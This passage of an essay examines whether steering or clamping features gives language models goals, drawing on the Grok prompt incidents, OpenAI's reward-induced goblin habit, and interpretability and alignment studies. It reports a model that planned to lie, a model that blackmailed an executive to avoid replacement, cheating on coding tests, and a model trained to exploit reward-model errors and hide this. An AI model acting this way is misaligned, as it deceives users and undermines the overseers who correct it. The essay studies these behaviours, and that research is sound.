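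A smaller incident occurred in February. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Grok briefly censored answers saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. Such an omission is harder to notice than irrelevant remarks about South Africa.

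Even when a company publishes its prompts, outsiders have to trust that they are complete. After Grok posted antisemitic material in July 2025, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The company quoted a line of prompt text about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that line in xAI's published prompt history, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

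By November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were publishing system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were not for their leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. Even publishing the complete prompt would not reveal a clamp, because a clamp is not part of the prompt.

### OpenAI's goblins

A second fixation arose unintentionally from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors increasingly often over several versions.

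OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

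With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and the company found that most of them came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes goblins almost 80 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used to train this personality. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

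OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. The company thinks some of the model's own answers went into later training data and strengthened the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit.

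OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5 when the model runs in Codex, the company's coding tool. The instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), tells the model never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. Anyone can read the instruction, and OpenAI even published a command for removing it. By contrast, even OpenAI took months to discover that a reward it had designed was causing the habit.

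In this case, the trained behavior spread well beyond the condition in which OpenAI rewarded it, so a developer can't assume that training will confine a slant to chosen situations better than a clamp would. OpenAI wasn't trying to keep the goblins to that condition, though, and a deliberate attempt with counterexamples might have done better.

### A slant that nobody complains about

These two fixations became public because they were strange. Grok brought up South Africa under a photo from a dog show, and a coding assistant talked about goblins. They are weak evidence of how often mild slants occur, because a slant that no one notices goes unreported. In the book-buying experiment, most people failed to notice even active persuasion by a chatbot.

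The goblin habit in its early stage is the more useful comparison. At first it could be seen only by counting the word "goblin" across a great many conversations, and OpenAI did that because somebody had suggested the word. A brand name or a political phrase might increase just as much without anyone thinking to count it.

Testing for a particular slant is fairly easy once someone suspects it. Suppose an ordinary model picks one side of a political question half the time, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the altered version picks that side 75% of the time, which is close to the shift Anthropic's anti-abortion feature might produce, the auditor needs about 60 independent answers from each version. If it picks that side 55% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,600 from each. Software can collect that many quickly, but no single user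 would see the pattern.

It is harder to get an unaltered version for comparison. With an open-weight model, an auditor can download the original and ask it and the hosted version the same questions. The host's system prompt and sampling settings can also change the answers, so a difference shows that something has changed, but not that the change is a clamp. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare it with earlier versions or with competitors, which differ for many innocent reasons.

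A prompt-pair test doesn't require access to the unmodified model. The auditor makes the same request twice with one detail reversed, such as a speech praising a Democratic senator and then one praising a Republican, and compares the results. This can reveal a slant but not its source, and it works only on subjects with a natural opposite.

### Rules on an undisclosed slant

As of December 2026, the rules that apply to a hidden slant mostly concern its effects or the failure to disclose it. They don't treat a clamp differently from a prompt that has the same result.

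The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the ban applies only if all its conditions are met (Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

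The ban can apply even if no one intended the deception, according to DLA Piper's summary of the draft guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the European Parliament's amendments extended the ban to systems that distort behavior without anyone intending it. In principle, then, even an accidental slant could fall under the ban.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most cases. Recommending one running shoe over another would not meet it, and recommending an overpriced flight probably would not either. Promoting payday loans to someone in financial distress comes closer. A political slant is harder to judge because the harm would be spread over many people who each received a slightly one-sided answer. Such an answer also probably does not count as subliminal. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes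 subliminal techniques as stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, such as images flashed during a video, but a user can read every word of a slanted reply. "Deceptive" seems to fit better if the company presents its chatbot as neutral.

Advertising law is more likely to apply to a paid slant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the commission has long treated ads that pass for independent content as potentially deceptive. EU consumer law prohibits undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for higher search rankings. These rules predate chatbots, but a clamp that promoted a sponsor's brand without a label would raise the same problem as an unlabeled paid article. The EU's separate ban on subliminal commercial communications is part of its audiovisual media law, so it does not clearly cover a text chatbot.

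The US government has the most direct rules on political slant, but only for models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be neutral and nonpartisan. As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) instructed federal agencies on the requirement in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily find them. An undisclosed political clamp would clearly break this rule, but a slant the vendor disclosed might not.

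Agencies can ask for more information when they think the use of a model calls for it. For example, they can ask a vendor that did not develop the model what controls it has added to change the outputs. Vought's examples of such controls are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and content filters. They do not include steering, but the general wording would cover it. The memo also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which discourages one of the more direct checks for a stored vector. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

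Contract terms differ between agencies. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for systematic ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. A contractor that adapts someone else's model must, on request, describe its modifications and their expected effect on bias. If a contractor breaks the clause and does not fix the violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

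The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has a looser clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments after industry objected. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model's outputs materially more biased. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that fits Grok's replies about South Africa. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking is still to come.

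The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates implement the original neutrality principles and that the covering memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. These procurement rules do not apply to a chatbot that a company offers only to the public.

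## Why a clamped feature is not yet a goal

Whether a slanted model violates a law or contract depends on its effects, and a goal and a habit can have the same effects. The difference matters when someone tries to stop the behavior. A model with a verbal habit will probably repeat it after a user complains, while a model pursuing a goal might apologize, drop the subject and try another approach an hour later.

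### Five marks of a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system works toward by choosing different means in different circumstances. Five marks help to tell it from a fixation:

1. The system selects means. It takes whatever steps lead to the outcome, including steps that don't resemble it.
2. It adapts to obstacles, and looks for another route when one is blocked.
3. Its behavior depends on its beliefs about what works. If it learns that a method fails, it gives the method up.
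4. It waits or stays silent when that helps.
5. It persists over a long task and comes back to the outcome after a detour.

The table compares what users saw with what one would expect if Golden Gate Claude had the goal of getting people to visit the bridge.

| Mark | A model that wanted visitors | Golden Gate Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Selects means | Asks when the user is free and helps plan the trip | Talks about the bridge itself, even in a recipe |
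| Adapts to obstacles | Tries a new approach when the user objects | Apologizes or denies it, then mentions the bridge again |
| Depends on beliefs | Stops if mentions put people off | No known test |
| Waits or stays silent | Says nothing where a mention can't help | Repeatedly loses a game of not mentioning it |
| Persists | Returns to the plan after other business | Returns to the subject throughout |

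Only the last row looks like a match, but the persistence there comes from outside the model, because the software reapplies the clamp at every token.

One contrast shows the difference most clearly. A tourist asks how to spend an afternoon in San Francisco, and another user asks whether a home office is tax deductible. A model that wanted visitors would pick the reply $r$ that makes a visit most likely:

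$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; P(\text{visit} \mid r, \text{situation})$$

Recommending the bridge to the tourist might raise that probability from 40% to 60%. Mentioning the bridge in the tax answer would have almost no effect on it, and might make the user less willing to ask for travel advice later. The model would therefore recommend the bridge to the tourist and leave it out of the tax answer.

The clamped model mentions the bridge in both cases. How much clamping raises the feature's activation depends on how active the feature already is, not on whether anyone will visit. The increase may be slightly smaller for the tourist, because talk of San Francisco sightseeing may already activate the feature a little.

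The transcripts also fit the view that the model's goal is to mention the bridge as often as possible, which would make the tax answer a success. But this view predicts nothing beyond the model mentioning the bridge everywhere. One could test for the goal by offering the model a trade, such as ten replies without the bridge in exchange for a long essay about it afterwards. A model that was maximizing mentions would try to leave the bridge out of those ten replies. The game that riceissa played offered no such reward, and nobody seems to have tried this test.

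A system might also have a goal but be too incompetent to pursue it sensibly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of behavior can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of a goal. This is a weak argument that Golden Gate Claude had a goal, because the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet could easily answer a tax question without mentioning a bridge.

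Their own experiments include a test of the first mark. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze, drawn in text, toward a goal square. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal.

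However, the model was still somewhat drawn to the key even when the key was useless. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key lying on one of them in about two thirds of runs. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key. A model can evidently be distracted by an irrelevant object while pursuing a goal. Golden Gate Claude resembles an agent that goes for the key in every maze, whether or not there is a door.

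### Talk about a goal and pursuit of one

Templeton and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's paper that feature steering can change a model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases". This is a weaker claim than some readers took it to be, because it refers to goals the model states. A model that says it longs for visitors may not try to attract them, and testing whether it would requires giving it some means of acting.

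The same distinction applies to the more alarming features in the dictionaries, such as one for treacherous turns and another for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The passages that activate them most strongly are ordinary text, such as a warning that a prosecutor need not keep a promise, or a story about a man who held his peace for nearly ten years. A model needs such concepts to follow a plot. Templeton and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily have malicious goals when a feature for dangerous AI fires. They leave for future work the question of which features activate when someone asks Claude about its goals.

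Clamping a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, shows the difference between a clamped feature and a goal. The clamped model wrote a program with a working backdoor, added helpful comments and named a variable `socket_backdoor`. Anyone trying to get the backdoor through a code review would have chosen a less obvious name. The feature activates on discussions of backdoors, and the clamp produced the sort of code that would appear in such a discussion.

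### The secrecy feature

One result in the same paper is harder to explain this way. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum and let the model reason in a scratchpad before answering. There it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

Planning a lie looks like choosing a means to an end. It also involves saying one thing in private and another in public, which is close to the fourth mark and well beyond anything the bridge clamp produced. If the clamp had only made the model more likely to bring up secrecy, the model might have talked about spies instead of planning a lie.

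The clamp could have given the model a disposition, a role or a goal. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way whatever one is trying to achieve. A secretive person, for example, is secretive about both birthdays and bank accounts. If the clamp gave the model a role, the model was continuing the text as a secretive character would. A goal would be more specific, such as keeping one piece of information from one person.

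The evidence best fits a disposition. The feature's strongest examples include covert operations, companies under secret court orders and people who donate anonymously, so it seems to track a way of acting that people adopt for many purposes. The clamp doesn't specify what to hide or from whom, so the model had to get that from the prompt or make it up.

The model may well also be playing a role, since playing a secretive character is one way for a language model to behave secretively. This makes little difference to the user, who is still being lied to if the model lies in character.

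Two more tests could show whether the model had a goal. The first is to tell the model that the user already knows the secret. A model with the goal of keeping the information from the user would have no reason to go on lying, while a merely secretive one might stay evasive. The second is to remove the clamp after the model has written its plan. The unsteered model might carry out the plan, which would still be in the text, or it might read it and object. Templeton and colleagues report neither test. If the model did follow the plan after the clamp was removed, even brief steering could have lasting effects on a long task.

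### Steering a character

Two studies from 2025 steered character more broadly. One of them, *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), started from a written description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. A language model used the description to write instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and questions to ask. The researchers built a contrast vector from answers with and without the trait. Adding this vector to the activations of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made the trait appear in their answers.

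OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on the speech of morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original model produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored the model's behavior.

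These results show that steering can change more than the topic a model talks about. A model steered toward an evil character will give bad advice about both money and medicine, with different words and different harms each time, which is more flexible than bringing up a bridge. But "evil" and "secretive" describe traits rather than outcomes. Neither vector specifies a victim or a plan, and the evidence comes mostly from answers to single questions, which give a model little chance to pursue a goal.

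### Emotion directions in agents

Anthropic has since tested steering while a model carried out tasks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

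The researchers first measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud the elderly, by asking which it would prefer in every possible pair. Then they steered the model on the words describing half of the activities, adding a vector half as long as the typical residual stream vector. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would turn an even chance of choosing the activity into about 77% and 15%, respectively.

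The researchers steered only at the words describing an activity, so the intervention may have made that activity seem more pleasant without changing the model's preference for pleasant things.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes the tests with more at stake. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, it learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

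The results for anger are the most informative about goals. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. A model trying to avoid replacement would have kept that leverage, so strong steering seems to have interfered with how the model chose its means.

Steering the model toward "desperate" also increased cheating on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. Its reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical, and in those cases an observer would not have guessed from the text that anyone had steered the model.

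In all of these experiments, the scenario supplied the goal, whether that was staying in service or passing the coding tests. Steering changed how far the model would go to achieve it. This could be dangerous in an agent, but it isn't the same as giving the agent a new goal.

It is also uncertain what these directions represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may represent situations that go with an emotion, rather than the emotion itself. In stories about desperate people, for instance, the characters tend to have little time and few options. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may affect their vectors. If the objection is right, the "desperate" direction represents the model's circumstances as dire, and the model responds as the characters in such stories would.

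### Finding the decision without being able to change it

*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a smaller experiment on the open model Gemma 3 12B, tried to steer the decision to blackmail directly. It used a similar scenario, in which the model blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of repeated runs of the same prompt. The experiment trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict which runs would end in blackmail.

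The probes gave no reliable signal at the point where the model first noticed the affair. By the end of its reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC of about 0.74, meaning it had about a 74% chance of ranking a randomly chosen blackmail run above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50%.

Pushing against this "decision" direction only lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Removing the direction from all 48 layers brought the rate down to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. A direction built from 20 pairs of sentences that differed only in being desperate or calm worked much better.

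| Push along the "desperate versus calm" direction | Runs with blackmail | Runs with coherent text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 toward calm | 0% | 73% |
| 1 toward calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| 1 toward desperate | 80% | 80% |
| 2 toward desperate | 0% | 7% |
| 2 along a random direction | 0% | 0% |

With only 15 to 20 runs in each condition, the rise from 67% to 80% amounts to two or three runs and could easily be chance. The fall to 13% is more convincing, although there was no random direction of the same size to compare it with. At twice that strength, four random directions left no coherent text, while the push toward calm left most of the text intact.

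The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so it is odd that only one of them worked. They were steered at different layers and on different scales, which could explain the difference. Steering might still be able to change the decision, but here a direction that predicted the choice was not enough to control it.

### Moving a target in a maze

The clearest case of an intervention on something like a goal comes from an older study of a much simpler system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

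Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes separated, predicted which route the network took in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing the cheese route would have been right in 71.4%. The researchers conclude that the network had at least two goals and that its surroundings determined which one it pursued.

The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 in all. In 11 of the grids, the high values follow the position of the cheese. The researchers set a single number in one of these 11 grids to +5.5 and changed nothing else. The network then often headed for the corresponding place in the maze instead of the real cheese.

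This intervention does better on the five marks than the bridge clamp. The edit specifies a place, and the network navigates there around the walls, taking a different route in each maze.

It worked only in part, however. To measure success, the researchers took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

$$\bar{p} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

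This probability averaged 0.647 per move over all the squares in a set of small mazes when the researchers edited one grid, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is only about 1%, though a network that takes a wrong turn can still reach the target. Squares far from the usual path to the top right corner were harder to target. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

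The edit also may not have changed a goal at all. The grids represent where the cheese is, so a high number in a new place may make the network act as if the cheese were there. The network would still be looking for cheese, as its training had taught it to do, but in the wrong place. The bridge clamp may similarly make the later layers respond as if the conversation were already about the bridge.

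### An objective installed by training

Training can produce something closer to a hidden agenda. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. The objective was to get higher scores by exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

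The researchers began with invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and not to admit what it was doing.

A model that puts chocolate in every recipe looks much like Golden Gate Claude, and 47 trained habits would not by themselves be a goal. The important evidence is that the model also exploited the other five biases, which it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. This fits the third mark, because the model's behavior followed from what it had learned about how to score well. With different documents, the model would presumably have behaved differently, whereas new information about tourism would not change what a clamp adds.

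The concealment is weaker evidence because the researchers trained the model to deny its objective. Its denials therefore don't show that it had worked out for itself that hiding the objective would help.

The researchers also asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only converse with the model, roughly as a member of the public can with a commercial chatbot.

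### Retargeting the search

If a trained model does contain a goal, someone might be able to change it by editing the place where the model stores it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, as a way to make AI safe. The proposal, known as "retargeting the search", has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intentions.
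2. Find the part of the model that searches for ways to achieve things.
3. Connect the two, so that the search works toward that concept.

A car's route planner stores the destination separately from its knowledge of roads. The driver can change the destination from a hospital to a beach, and the same software will find the way using the same knowledge. If language models were built like this, clamping a feature in the part that stores the destination would install a goal.

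Wentworth's plan assumes that a model's concepts match the ones people use and that the model contains a general search process whose target one can replace. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption, arguing that a model might have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about.

Most of the discussion under Wentworth's post concerned the second assumption. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves but relies on specialized shortcuts to judge which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its aim to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless, and so would its tables of solved endgames. Another commenter expected a model to consider perhaps ten plans and choose the best. Most of the intelligence would then be in generating the plans, and changing the target used for the final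 choice would not change which plans the model generated.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people take on unfamiliar tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas, so they must have a search process that can accept new targets. But he thought most people seldom use it and act mostly from habit.

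*Searching for Search* raises a more basic problem, that nobody has a clear enough idea of what "search" would look like inside a neural network to know what to look for. The maze network is at least a reason to doubt that a language model's goal would be a single feature. It was tiny and only had to reach a place, yet it had more than one goal and represented the cheese's location in many parts of the network at once.

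The evidence from language models is limited. Arghal and colleagues partly reconstructed the maze, the agent's position and its next few moves from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. The map was coarse, and the model did not store it in a simple linear form. Clamping fixes a feature's value along one direction, so it might not move the goal on such a map even if an engineer knew exactly where the model stored it.

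When a language model works as an agent, the prompt is often the closest thing it has to a setting that specifies its goal. The travel-site assistant that promoted expensive flights got its goal from a few sentences of instructions, which stayed in its context throughout the conversation. An operator can rewrite those sentences without knowing anything about the model's internals.

### Accurate representations that don't give control

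Wentworth's plan also assumes that someone who finds the right representation can use it to change behavior. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave language models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard needing urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers conclude that the model had nearly all the information it needed and failed to act on it.

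They then tried several ways of getting Qwen to detect the 79 hazards it had missed. The last column of the table shows how many of its 65 correct detections each method lost.

| Intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting one layer toward its state in successful cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
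| Adding a "success" vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the same vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method failed to correct about three quarters of the errors. At a strength of 1, a random direction corrected seven missed hazards, more than the vector did. A second model, which Guide Labs built to run its reasoning through 33,732 labeled medical concepts, did no better. Changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected, and changing random concepts had a similar effect.

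The clamping result is weaker than it looks. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token, which is not very sparse. They clamped features to one or two times their average value in cases the model had got right, whereas the clamps that worked on Claude 3 Sonnet typically went above the feature's maximum value. Since the clamp changed no outcome in either direction, it probably had very little effect on the model.

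The probe's score may also overestimate what the model knew. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only told the two sources apart, perhaps by their style, would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. A probe also learns from the correct labels, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's later layers could use it.

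Even so, the gap is large and consistent with the Gemma experiment. Even if an engineer could read a model's goal from a direction, pushing along that direction might not change what the model pursued.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed individual features of the small model Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. Few features had the same effect in every context. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects. Features connected with operations, such as copying whichever word followed a pattern earlier in the text, had effects that varied widely, because the right word to copy is different in every prompt.

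A goal would probably be more like an operation, such as copying, than like a fact about a city. A model trying to get people to visit the bridge might next need to ask about dates, give a bus timetable or say nothing, so a feature that helped it pursue visits could not favor the same words every time. The Golden Gate Bridge feature made a striking demonstration partly because its effects were so consistent. Hoang and colleagues removed features rather than turning them up, so it is still unknown what strongly clamping a feature for an operation would do.
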